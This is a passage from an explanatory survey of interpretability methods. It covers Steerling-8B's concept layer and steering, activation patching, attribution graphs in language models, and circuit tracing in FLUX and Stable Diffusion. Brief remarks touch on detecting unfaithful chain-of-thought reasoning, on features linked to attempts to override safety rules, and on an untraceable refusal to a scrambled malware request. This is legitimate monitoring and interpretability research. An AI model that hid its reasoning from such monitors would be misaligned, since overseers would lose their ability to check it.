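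Guide Labs has described this view in different ways. In the model's announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), it said that the model could trace any token to its training data. A month later, in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), it promised to trace an output to the specific documents "that shaped it". The full account, which is more careful, says that the method measures similarity, not causation, and does not estimate the effect of removing a document.

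### Steering through the concept layer

If the concepts drive the output, changing them should change the output. To strengthen a concept, Guide Labs adds its vector to the model's activations at every masked position, from a chosen layer onwards. To weaken a concept, Guide Labs lowers only the logits that the concept would have raised, because subtracting its vector can also affect unrelated words. For example, subtracting the vector for academic publishing made words about publishing less likely, but it also raised the logits of words such as "breakpoints", whose output vectors point in the opposite direction.

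An early version of the model responded poorly to steering. On a variant of the AxBench test that rated only the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, steering scored 1.02 out of 2, compared with 1.16 for prompting. For about a third of the concepts, no steering strength activated the concept in the bottleneck. Guide Labs then added short training phases in which the model had to respond to an added concept vector by activating that concept and favouring words typical of it. The steering score had risen to 1.15 by the end of this stage, which also included other changes.

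That makes steering more useful for controlling outputs, but harder to use as evidence of how the model normally produces them. A model trained to write about baseball when someone adds the baseball vector may not rely on that vector when it mentions baseball without steering.

An outside test of steering had discouraging results. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave Steerling-8B 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model recognized 51 of the hazards. The researchers then tried to correct its mistakes on the cases written by a doctor, where it had caught 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, they overwrote the values of the 20 concepts most associated with that type of hazard. Oddly, setting these concepts to zero worked best, correcting 17 of the misses but spoiling 25 of the correct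 answers. Setting random concepts to zero corrected 26 and spoiled 29.

Basu and colleagues attribute the failure to the concept layer, where 99.92% of the values were below 0.01, and conclude that this layer contributes very little to the model's computation. This could be true of the named concepts even if the 88% figure is correct, because that figure includes the unnamed ones. But setting values to zero should change very little if they are already close to zero, and it is strange that doing so spoiled more than half of the correct answers. The baseline answers came from random sampling, so ordinary variation between runs may explain many of the changes. The test also overwrote concept values directly, whereas Guide Labs adds vectors in earlier layers. The results don't support the claim that users can correct errors by editing concepts, but the test can't reliably show whether the concepts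 matter.

### What the concept layer costs

Engineers have long worried that making a model interpretable makes it less capable. To measure any loss, Guide Labs trained ordinary and diffusion language models of many sizes, with and without the concept layer, over a roughly thousandfold range of computing power. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that the layer shifted the relationship between computing power and performance by a small, fixed amount, so the penalty did not grow with computing power. Four measures of interpretability, including the share of the logits that comes from concepts, improved as computing power increased.

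The smallest models complicate this comparison because the library is the same size for every model. The concept layer made up about 89% of the parameters of a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% of Steerling-8B's. Guide Labs acknowledges that this puts the smallest models with the layer at a disadvantage and makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is. The trend from the small models still predicted Steerling-8B's loss fairly well (2.61, compared with an actual 2.72).

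The base version of Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six other open models of similar size, which took roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power to train, averaged 57.8%. Guide Labs' claim that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of its peers is based on these averages. The peers ranged from 48.2% for Llama 2 to 67.3% for OLMo 2. After instruction tuning, Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five peers.

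None of these peers is a copy of Steerling-8B without the concept layer, so the gap also reflects differences in data, computing power and training method. In a smaller experiment that isolated one part of the concept layer's effect on performance, Guide Labs removed the residual, which forced the whole prediction through the named and unnamed concepts. Performance fell enough that the researchers kept the residual.

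### Why an exact split can still mislead

Guide Labs argues that Steerling-8B's explanations are faithful because the concepts are part of the calculation that produces each logit. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* distinguishes this causal faithfulness from semantic faithfulness, which requires a concept's name to describe what its value represents. Splitting each logit exactly into concept contributions helps only with causal faithfulness. If someone swapped the names "contract law" and "gardening", every contribution would stay the same, but explanations using those names would be wrong.

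Concept leakage is a subtler failure, in which a concept's value carries information not covered by its name. The paper's example is a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. This can easily happen when concept values are graded. If "sports" were 0.7 in passages about men and 0.9 in passages about women, it would look active in both, and the model could use the difference to choose between "he" and "she". The contribution of "sports" to the word "she" would be numerically correct, but the reader would be misled about why the model chose that word.

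One way to keep extra information out of the concept values is to replace the model's estimates with the labels during training. Each label is either 0 or 1, so it can't encode anything in the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. Guide Labs used labels all the time at first, then about half the time, and phased them out over the last 150 billion tokens before instruction tuning. The model has to learn to work without labels because none are available when it generates text, but once it uses its own estimates, they can carry extra information again. The penalty for wrong concepts still applies, but in a passage labelled "sports" it is satisfied once the concept is strongly active at a single token, so the values at the other tokens can vary freely.

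The unnamed channel can also carry information about the named concepts. Guide Labs penalizes correlation between the two channels, which is stricter than requiring them to be at right angles and would catch the black wings example. But the penalty only catches linear relationships. If a named value is equally often −1, 0 or 1 and an unnamed value is its square, the two are uncorrelated, even though the unnamed value always shows whether the named one is zero. Guide Labs' measure of overlap also rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction tuning, so the channels are less separate in the instruction-tuned version.

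A discussion of the release on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, raised the concern that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no effect on its decisions. Active concepts directly affect the logits, but the concept layer comes after all the transformer layers, which may already have made much of the decision. Those layers could determine a statute and its number, and "contract law" could then become active because a citation is coming. The concept would contribute to the logit of every digit without showing how the model arrived at the number.

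## Tracing circuits in language models

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out a computation. To explain how a model arrived at the number of a statute, for example, a researcher has to find the parts that computed the digits and work out what they passed to one another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, presents circuits as a way to overcome the main weakness of feature analysis, which describes activations in isolation even though many behaviours depend on several parts working together across layers.

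### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching. A researcher picks two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, runs the model on both and records the activations. She then runs the second prompt again, replaces one activation with its recorded value from the first prompt, and measures how far the answer moves towards the first prompt's answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) credits the open library TransformerLens with making such experiments practical without large computers, because it lets researchers record and replace activations in models such as GPT-2 while the models run.

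In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used patching and related experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model with 144 attention heads. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the answer changes to "John". A suitable attribution target is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", written $D$. The share of the difference between the two prompts that a patch restores is

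$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{second}}}{D_{\text{first}} - D_{\text{second}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 3 for the first prompt and −3 for the second. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises $D$ from −3 to −1, the patch restores 2/6, or a third, of the difference.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 heads. Some detect that a name occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from the repeated name. The last group, the name movers, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all the other heads with averages from similar sentences, $D$ was still 87% of its original size.

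They also found that switching off the name movers hurt performance surprisingly little, because other heads took over their role. A small effect from switching off a component is therefore weak evidence that the component did nothing in the original run. Identifying the heads also did not show what information they exchange. The original account described the circuit as tracking the position of the repeated name, but later work with sparse autoencoders suggested that it tracks whether the name came before or after "and".

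### Building an attribution graph

An attention head that moves names in one sentence may do something unrelated in another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) therefore builds circuits out of features. Its method, developed at Anthropic, produces an attribution graph for one output token on one prompt.

Circuits are difficult to trace with sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into features at one point in the network. A feature's effect on a later layer passes through an MLP, where it depends on all the other features. A transcoder can replace the MLP, and each of its features adds a fixed vector, scaled by the feature's activation, to the output.

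Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can also write to all later layers. If $x^\ell$ is the activation that the features at layer $\ell$ read, their values $a^\ell$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat y^\ell$ are

$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}\,x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The training objective resembles that of a sparse autoencoder. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features.

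Replacing all the MLPs with these features gives a replacement model, but it is not very accurate. For a research model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original about half the time, in a test limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore build a local replacement model. At every layer and position, they add back the difference between the MLP's real output and the features' reconstruction of it. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the divisors that rescale activations between layers, at their values from the original run.

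All activations and logits now match the original model's exactly. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms absorb whatever the features miss, much as the residual does in Steerling-8B. Its purpose is to make the arithmetic simple. With the MLPs replaced and attention frozen, one feature affects another only through additions and multiplications by fixed numbers. The link from a source feature $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

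$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ adds up all the direct routes between the two. The links into a feature sum to its value before the threshold. As an invented example, take a feature that promotes the word "Austin". If it receives 2.4 from "Texas", 1.2 from "say a capital", 0.4 from "Dallas" and −0.3 from an error term, its value is 3.7. Without "Texas" it would be 1.3, and if the threshold were 1.5, the feature would switch off altogether.

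The full graph also contains the prompt's tokens, the error terms and the most likely output tokens, and even a short prompt can produce millions of links. To prune it, the researchers take the absolute value of each link, which preserves strong inhibition, and rescale the links into each node to add up to 1. They then add up the influence along routes of every length, using the same matrix sum that Walker and Ewetz use to trace credit through generated sentences, although Walker and Ewetz discard negative scores. Finally, they remove nodes with little influence on the output. With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and lowers the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

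A person then groups the remaining features by the role they play. In a prompt about the acronym of an invented "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different letter cases and contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers merged the three features into one group, or supernode.

The graph describes the local replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about how the original model works. To test it, researchers weaken or reverse a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

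### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized an association between the two cities.

In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. The "Texas" features and this group both activate features that promote "Austin". The "Dallas" features also link directly to the "Austin" features, so the model appears to combine the two-step route through "Texas" with a shortcut.

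The researchers finalized their labels and groups, then inhibited one group at a time in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

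Suppressing features can change an answer just by damaging the model, so swapping in other features is a stronger test. The researchers ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded the features for California. They then went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". General damage would be very unlikely to produce the capital of the state whose features they had activated. Similar swaps worked for places that are not American states, though some needed stronger activation, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into this circuit.

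In another case, the model completed a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the line's wording as well as its ending. In 25 other poems, injecting a planned word at the line break made the line end with that word 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either the dictionary lacked the right features for the rest, or the model does not always plan.

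The case most similar to the statute's number is an academic citation. The model predicted the year 1995 in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The graph contained a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which also helps the model compute 36 + 59. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and adding 36 gives 1995. Replacing this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9 changed the prediction to 1998. At least part of the date therefore came from arithmetic rather than a memorized citation, and neither the words of the prompt nor a list of topics would reveal this.

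These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them what they judged to be satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library that lets other groups build attribution graphs for popular open models, with a website for exploring them. Training the dictionaries remains a large part of the work. Jin and Harrasse's *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models* presents CLT-Forge, an open library for training them that can handle 1.5 million features for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs. Jin and Harrasse also traced four small models trained on different mixtures of languages. In all four, the middle layers had more features that were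 active across languages than the first and last layers did, even when English made up 90% of the training text.

### Explaining where attention goes

Freezing attention makes the graph easy to compute but leaves out how the model determines which earlier tokens to use. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original graph links the first "Sally" directly to the output. That link is obvious from the text, and the graph doesn't explain why attention went to that token rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues called their graphs essentially useless in many cases of this kind.

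A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled in part of the gap. As in image generators, a head's attention score is the dot product of a query and a key, here from the current position and an earlier one. If a sparse autoencoder splits the two activations into features with values $a_i$ and $b_j$ and directions $u_i$ and $v_j$, the score splits into pairs:

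$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\,x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\left(u_i^\top W_{QK}\,v_j\right) + \text{terms for biases and errors}$$

Here $W_{QK}$ combines the matrices that produce queries and keys. A large term means the two features together draw attention to that position. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each link in the graph, so they know which heads to examine.

For the second "Aunt", the important heads responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. The researchers reversed the "name of aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the computation of these heads' attention scores. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of all heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending, later heads compensate, like the heads that took over from the name movers in GPT-2.

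The method also produced an unexpected result. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model did not seem to work out the banana's colour first and then compare it with "yellow". Some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they did not. Strengthening "red" and weakening "yellow" in these heads' queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

Kamath and colleagues kept the number of possible routes through attention manageable by using sparse autoencoders at every layer instead of transcoders. But this makes the links through MLPs nonlinear, so they may hold only for very small changes on the prompt being studied. An attention score also doesn't determine by itself how much attention a position receives, because the softmax weighs it against the scores of other positions.

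Other researchers analyze attention without large dictionaries. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for the few directions in an activation through which one token affects a head's attention to another. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* likewise splits the query-key space into a few interpretable components.

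### From one token to a paragraph

An attribution graph normally explains one token and takes the text before it as given. If the letter to the landlord reads "pursuant to section 12", the graph for "12" may lead back to the word "section". The model also wrote "section", and explaining that word takes another graph. Explaining every token of a 300-token letter would take 300 graphs. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average of 235 features were active per token, or about 70,000 for the whole letter.

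One could try to join the graphs by continuing into a word's own graph whenever a route ends at a word the model wrote, which is how Walker and Ewetz connect their scores for sentences. However, the software draws a token at random between one graph and the next. Weakening a feature might lower the probability of "section" from 0.9 to 0.7 without changing the word drawn, or it might lead the software to draw "the" instead and change the rest of the letter. A graph explains why a token had a high logit, but if the software drew the third most likely token, the random draw is also part of the cause.

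For a fuller account, the researchers in the rhyme study computed separate graphs for "rabbit" and for the earlier word "like" and found the same planning features in both. They then intervened at the line break and regenerated the whole line 500 times per experiment. This is feasible for a short line with an obvious target, but harder for a stiff letter, which has no rhyme word to start from and whose tone may depend on hundreds of small choices.

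Several newer methods summarize longer outputs instead. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes building one graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces selected tokens and uses them to build a compact graph for each sentence. The choice of tokens then matters a great deal, because a graph for "12" would look very different from a graph for "pursuant" in the same sentence.

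*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) analyzes whole conversations by averaging activations over each turn. In one conversation, a model eventually produced repetitive, broken text. The attribution graph had 7,239 nodes and 10.4 million links, which pruning reduced to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 links. This was still too much to read, so the researchers selected a smaller part by hand. It connected the repetition to features for attempts to override safety rules, for nuclear weapons, and for standard safety disclaimers in earlier turns. When they instead summed ordinary token-level features over each turn, the repetition was connected to "chemical compound names" and "JSON".

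The first trail is much more plausible, but that doesn't show that it caused the repetition. To test this, researchers could weaken the feature for override attempts in the earlier turns and check whether the repetition stops. Averaging also discards word order within a turn, so a graph of this kind could suggest why a reply was hostile or legalistic but not why it cited section 12 in its second sentence.

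### Differences between the replacement and the original

A replacement model can match the original model's outputs while computing them differently. Cross-layer transcoders make this more likely because they compress the computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read, but it hides a process in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other over several layers. If the original model works that way, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

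Ameisen and colleagues measured how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between the earlier feature's influence on the later one in the graph and the effect of switching the earlier feature off was 0.72. They also compared the effects of making the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They conclude that the graphs may be accurate at a coarse level, with much room for improvement.

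Researchers can answer this objection by intervening in the original model, but some of these tests are weaker than they look. The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried different layers and reported the layer with the largest effect. In many of the experiments they held attention patterns fixed, so the tests could not show any effect through attention. The technique also holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some features before that layer will change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as a switch to "Sacramento".

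The error terms are another weak point because they feed into other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where they came from. When one prompt asked for malware in scrambled spelling, the model refused. The researchers could not trace what triggered the refusal because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. Unusual prompts are poorly represented in a dictionary's training data, and they may be the ones an investigator most wants to understand.

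Ordinary attribution graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people and facts suppress them. A model may invent a court case because something switched off a "can't answer" feature, but the graph would not show that feature. Ameisen and colleagues found such features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". Researchers would have no reason to make that comparison unless they already suspected suppression.

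Researchers rely on their own judgement to name and group features. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic grouping but found no method that covered all the cases they needed. They also did not measure how much of the output their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams deliberately omit parts that are necessary but uninteresting. Features are also easy to misname. From text examples alone, the researchers had concluded that one feature represents any sum ending in 5. They corrected this to adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 after checking the feature on every pair of two-digit numbers, a check that is not possible for features such as "refusal" or "formal tone".

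*ADAG* (2026) automates the descriptions. For each group, the system describes the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes, and a language model briefly summarizes both. One of its tests uses questions about state capitals, like the Dallas prompt. Automation would make it easier to apply one procedure to many prompts, but a language model can also produce a neater explanation than the evidence supports, and its summaries still need to be tested by intervention.

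### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even a circuit that passes every test may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to run every possible circuit with everything else removed, and they found 85 that got every answer right. On average, each of these circuits could be read as logic gates in 536 consistent ways.

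An algorithm can compute XOR in different ways, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The researchers took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched their intermediate steps. They tested each match by swapping internal values between inputs, as in the swap of Texas for California, and checking that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 ways of locating the algorithms in the network that passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm. A perfect score on swaps therefore does not show that the model uses only the proposed algorithm.

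Preferring the simplest circuit did not single one out either. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several tasks lowered the number, up to about four tasks, so a language model, which has to do many things, might have fewer possible readings. But a language model is also vastly larger, which could raise the number. Méloux and colleagues accept that results from such tiny networks may not carry over to large models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should have to show why.

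Attribution graphs avoid part of this problem. Running a circuit alone shows that it is enough to produce the answer, but several sufficient circuits can be active in the full network at once. An attribution graph breaks down the values computed in one run, and for a given transcoder, the unpruned graph is unique. However, the graph still depends on which transcoder is used. Sparse autoencoders trained from different random seeds can learn quite different features, and if transcoders do too, two graphs of the same answer could differ without either being wrong.

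Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. An engineer who wants to stop a model from inventing citations can use any circuit that lets them do so reliably. This view is less satisfactory for someone who asks whether the model recalled a statute's number or put it together from parts, since two circuits that pass the same tests could support opposite answers.

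## Tracing circuits in image generators

The first searches for the working parts of an image generator used a form of activation patching. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied it to Stable Diffusion and called it causal tracing. They generated a picture from a caption that named an artist, such as Van Gogh, then ran the model again with random noise added to the embedding of the artist's name, which removed the style from the picture. In a third run, they kept the noise but restored one layer's activations from the first run at every denoising step. If the style came back, that layer had carried information about it.

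Many layers in the denoising network could restore an attribute, and different attributes depended on different layers. The first self-attention layer, where image positions exchange information, mattered for style but not for objects, colours or actions. In the text encoder, only one layer mattered, the same one for all four attributes.

This simple result for the text encoder did not hold for two newer models, Stable Diffusion XL and DeepFloyd. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) therefore gave most of the cross-attention layers a prompt that named an artist and a few neighbouring layers the same prompt without the artist. They looked for the smallest group of layers where this change removed the style. In Stable Diffusion XL, three of the 70 layers were enough. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the prompt,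 so different layers controlled the British monarch's identity and the US president's.

The 2023 study had found cross-attention layers mostly unimportant. The two results are compatible. Restoring one layer tests whether that layer alone can bring the style back, while changing the prompt for a few layers tests whether the style survives without them, so any claim about where a model stores a style depends on the test.

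Nguyen, Phan and Doan (2024), in *Unveiling Concept Attribution in Diffusion Models*, scored individual weights instead of layers. Let $J$ measure how strongly the model responds to a concept, for example how much its noise prediction changes when "church" replaces an empty prompt. Setting the weight $w_i$ to zero then lowers $J$ by roughly

$$w_i\,\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_i}$$

A weight of 0.5 with a derivative of 2 would score 1. When the researchers zeroed the highest-scoring weights for "church" in Stable Diffusion 1.4, the share of church pictures that a classifier recognized fell from 76% to 2%, while accuracy on other objects fell from 78% to 73%. Erasing "garbage truck" lowered accuracy on other objects more, from 77% to 64%. These results only partly support the researchers' hypothesis that a few weights hold a concept and that removing them leaves other concepts unaffected.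 They also found that removing weights with negative scores made a concept more likely to appear.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) built attribution graphs for FLUX to try to trace how, for example, the words "stop sign" lead to a red patch in a picture. A list of important layers or weights doesn't show this.

### Attribution graphs for FLUX

Most of the experiments used FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of FLUX that makes a picture in four denoising steps. Its first 19 blocks keep text and image in separate streams. Each stream has its own MLPs, and the two exchange information only through attention. At the resolution used, the image stream has 1,024 positions, one for each patch of the picture, and the text stream has 512. The remaining 38 blocks process both streams together with the same weights.

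Mazur and colleagues trained a transcoder for the MLP of each stream in each of the first 16 blocks. That makes 32 transcoders with 49,152 features each. Unlike a language model, FLUX uses the same MLPs on nearly pure noise and on an almost finished picture. Each transcoder therefore receives the denoising step $t$ and uses it to rescale and shift its input $x$:

$$x_{\text{mod}} = x \odot (1 + s(t)) + b(t)$$

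The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying matching entries. In tests on two blocks, leaving out this adjustment roughly doubled the text transcoder's error in one block. In the other, the transcoder needed several times as many active features to reach the same error. Leaving out the adjustment made little difference in the image stream, which is surprising because the noise is there. When the researchers replaced all 32 MLPs with transcoders, the pictures kept their composition and style but differed in fine detail.

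To trace a single run, they add back the transcoders' errors and freeze the attention patterns, as researchers do for language models. The attribution target is the value of one feature before its threshold, in one block and stream, at one position and one denoising step. A source feature with activation $z$ adds a multiple of its direction $d$ to the stream, after the block has multiplied each entry by a fixed number from a list $m$. If $g$ is the gradient of the target with respect to the stream at that point, the link from the source to the target has the weight

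$$A = z\,(g \odot m)^\top d$$

In an invented case with two entries, let $z=2$, $g=(3, 1)$, $m=(1, 0.5)$ and $d=(0.6, 0.8)$. Then $g \odot m$ is (3, 0.5), its dot product with $d$ is 2.2, and multiplying by $z$ gives the link a weight of 4.4. Gradients also pass through the frozen attention from one stream to the other, so a text feature on the word "sign" can link directly to an image feature on one patch.

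Each source has its own sources, and there are too many to trace, so the program follows only the most influential ones, up to 1,000 per graph. This takes about 40 minutes on one GPU. The program then merges the copies of a feature at different positions and removes weak nodes and links. For an image feature, this typically reduces about 10,000 nodes to 310, with some 16,000 links. Merging can hide a feature that raises the target from one patch and lowers it from another.

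### How the circuit changes during denoising

To see how the graphs change over time, Mazur and colleagues chose 20 pairs of a prompt and an image feature and traced each pair at all four denoising steps. For each graph, they calculated the share of the total absolute link weight that came from the text stream. They later repeated this at matching noise levels on FLUX.1 Dev, which takes 50 steps, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which takes 40. The table gives the average share from text.

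| Noise remaining | FLUX.1 Schnell | FLUX.1 Dev | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 77.9% | 91.5% |
| About 75% | 28.6% | 19.6% | 69.0% |
| About 50% | 11.1% | 10.8% | 56.2% |
| About 25% | 5.4% | 6.1% | 36.1% |

On FLUX.1 Schnell, the share of links between the streams also fell, from 14.9% to 2.0%. The high starting figure is partly to be expected, because the image stream contains only noise at first and can contribute little.

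An intervention provides stronger evidence. The researchers used 12 prompts with a cat in them, with three seeds each, and suppressed a group of text features for "cat" by multiplying their activations by −30. Doing this in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of the 36 pictures, while doing it in the last two steps removed it from none. This agrees with earlier work on Stable Diffusion by Tinaz and colleagues, who could change a picture's composition only in the early steps.

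The shift is partial in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The text stream still accounts for over a third of the attribution at the last noise level, and the share of links between the streams falls for only 12 of the 20 targets.

Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, found a similar decline in the same model with a different method. They trained a language model to answer questions about the picture using the image generator's activations. For pairs of prompts such as "red door" and "blue door", they used gradients to estimate how far each of 1,375 components moved the answer from one colour to the other. Attention to the text accounted for a smaller share of this estimated effect at later denoising steps.

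To test the scores, the researchers swapped the outputs of the top-scoring components between the two pictures. Swapping four changed the attribute in 56% of cases, compared with 7.5% for four random components. Swapping 32 changed it in 86% of cases, compared with 12.5% for 32 random ones. A language model judged all the results, and the researchers did not check its judgements against people's.

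The two studies differ on which blocks matter late in the process. Yamamoto and colleagues found that the MLPs in the earliest blocks, especially the first, became more important. Mazur and colleagues built graphs for features in one block of the same model, and found that most of the late image links came from the middle blocks and almost none from the first two. Both findings could be right, since Yamamoto and colleagues measured effects on an answer about the picture, while Mazur and colleagues counted links into individual features.

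### Why the white stop sign comes out red

When asked for "a white stop sign on the road", FLUX.1 Schnell usually draws a red one. It makes similar mistakes when asked for a black ladybird or a blue pomegranate. Across these three prompts, 17% of the pictures had the requested colour.

Mazur and colleagues found an image feature that is active on red areas of any object and traced which text features affect it for the stop sign. Features that associate "stop sign" with red had positive links to it, and features for "white" had negative ones. In an invented example, if the first group added 9 to the red feature's value and the second subtracted 5, the total would be 4. This is above the threshold of zero, so the feature would be active. Without the first group, the value would be −5 and the feature would stay off.

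The researchers tested this account by suppressing features, multiplying their activations by −80. Suppressing the red feature alone gave the requested colour in only a minority of the pictures, perhaps because the text features still pushed the picture towards red. When they also suppressed three of those text features, between 26 and 30 of the 30 pictures for each prompt had the right colour.

This intervention is extreme because it turns an activation of 2 into −160, and a transcoder feature is never negative in normal operation. But merely damaging the model would be unlikely to produce the right answer for a stop sign, a ladybird and a pomegranate, just as it would be unlikely to produce the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

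Changing four features might also work better than changing one, regardless of which three are added. To test this, the researchers compared several ways of choosing the three extra features, using eight prompts and 30 seeds. Three of these methods did not need a graph. The first picked the text features most active on the prompt, the second picked those whose activity stood out most compared with a neutral prompt, and the third picked those most often active together with the red feature across 48 prompts (co-activation). The table gives the percentage of pictures with each result. "Destroyed" means the object was no longer recognizable.

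| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature only | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| Plus three by activation | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| Plus three by contrast | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| Plus three by co-activation | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| Plus three from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

The graph's companions gave the requested colour far more often than the first two rules did. Their 5.4-point lead over co-activation was not statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects than co-activation did, by 7.9 points when one person labelled the pictures. When a vision-language model relabelled them, the gap shrank to 2.5 points and was no longer significant.

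The averages also depend heavily on the prompts. For "a blue strawberry on a white plate", the graph's companions destroyed the strawberry with all 30 seeds, and these were nearly all the objects they destroyed in the test. The researchers suggest that red is part of what makes a strawberry recognizable, so suppressing the association with red also removes the fruit.

The graph had a clearer advantage on the other two models. Among pictures that were red without any intervention, the graph's companions gave the requested colour in 81.9% of cases on FLUX.1 Dev, against 62.7% for co-activation, and destroyed the object in 7.2%, against 31.3%. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they gave the requested colour in 65.7% of cases, against 41.4%, but destroyed a third of the objects, against 57.6% for co-activation. The best evidence that the graph beats co-activation therefore relies entirely on the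 vision-language model's labels, because no person labelled these pictures.

### Suppression, reflections and negation

Unlike ordinary attribution graphs for language models, DifFRACT can trace an inactive feature, because it explains the feature's value before the threshold is applied. One graph for a "cat" image feature contained a text feature that is active on the word "dog" and has many negative links, which suggests that the text feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs.

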